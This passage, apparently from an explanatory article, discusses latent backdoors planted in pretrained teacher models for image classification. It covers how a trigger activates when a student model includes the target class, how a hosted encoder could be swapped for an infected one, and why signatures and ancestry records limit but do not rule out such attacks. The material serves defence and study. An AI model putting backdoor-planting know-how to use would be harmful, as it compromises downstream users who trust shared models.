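With p = 1% and N = 50, the probability that no infected teacher is discovered is about 61%. It would take about 300 infected teachers to bring that probability down to 5%. Nobody knows the real value of p, and 1% is only an illustration, but the steps needed for discovery suggest that p is small.

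A more reassuring explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that attackers have easier options. Malicious code in a model file runs as soon as a victim loads the file. A latent backdoor becomes active only if someone trains a student model that includes the target class, which may not happen for years, if at all, so it is of little use to most criminals. It might suit an attacker who is targeting a particular organisation and has some knowledge of which teacher model it uses.

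### What signatures and provenance records prove

A publisher can compute a short fingerprint of a model's weight file and sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the key's owner signed. If an attacker puts a latent backdoor into a copy of a well-known encoder and passes it off as the original, the check fails, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A signature therefore protects against this kind of attack much better than any of the detectors.

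Checking a model's signature does not show how its weights behave. In the scenario of Yao and colleagues, the attacker trains and releases the teacher, so he can give it a valid signature. The signature would also be valid if an employee of an honest publisher planted the backdoor before the company signed the file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* therefore distinguishes signing systems such as Sigstore, signed changes to a repository, and tools that trace a model's ancestry from an audit of the model's behaviour.

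A signature also stops matching once someone modifies the model, even harmlessly, because the file's bytes change. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. An intermediary can sign the new file, but the user then has to trust the intermediary as well. To rule out tampering, someone would have to repeat the modification from the signed original and compare the results, which is feasible for converting the file format but much harder for fine-tuning.

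Fixed fingerprints are particularly useful for students that fetch their frozen encoder separately. Ji and colleagues warned in 2018 that a malicious model could enter a system during maintenance, because developers are tempted to install updates without examining them closely. If an attacker replaced the hosted encoder with an infected version whose features for clean images were almost the same, the student's existing classification layer would continue to work. If y_t were already among the student's classes, the trigger could work without further training by the user. Software that accepts only the encoder's original fingerprint would reject the replacement.

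Most student models have no record of which model they came from. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, and that more than half have no model card. Later the same year, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, but that figure includes cards of only a few characters. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated", so a model with a card may still have no documented origin.

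Even a complete and truthful record of a teacher model's ancestry would not show that the model is free of backdoors. An infected copy of VGG-Face is still descended from VGG-Face, and an ancestry test would correctly confirm that. Training-data records have a similar weakness, because an attacker can list the public images used to train the original and leave out the few thousand used to plant the backdoor. These records are also becoming rarer. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

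Ancestry records would be most valuable after someone found an infected teacher. Horwitz and colleagues propose using a map of model families to pass on knowledge of an ancestor's biases to its descendants, and the same map could be used to pass on a warning about a backdoor. Users of the affected students could then test the known trigger directly and measure its flip rate. Owners of the many models that do not name a parent, and of private students missing from the map, would have to remember which teacher they had downloaded to know whether the warning applied to them.
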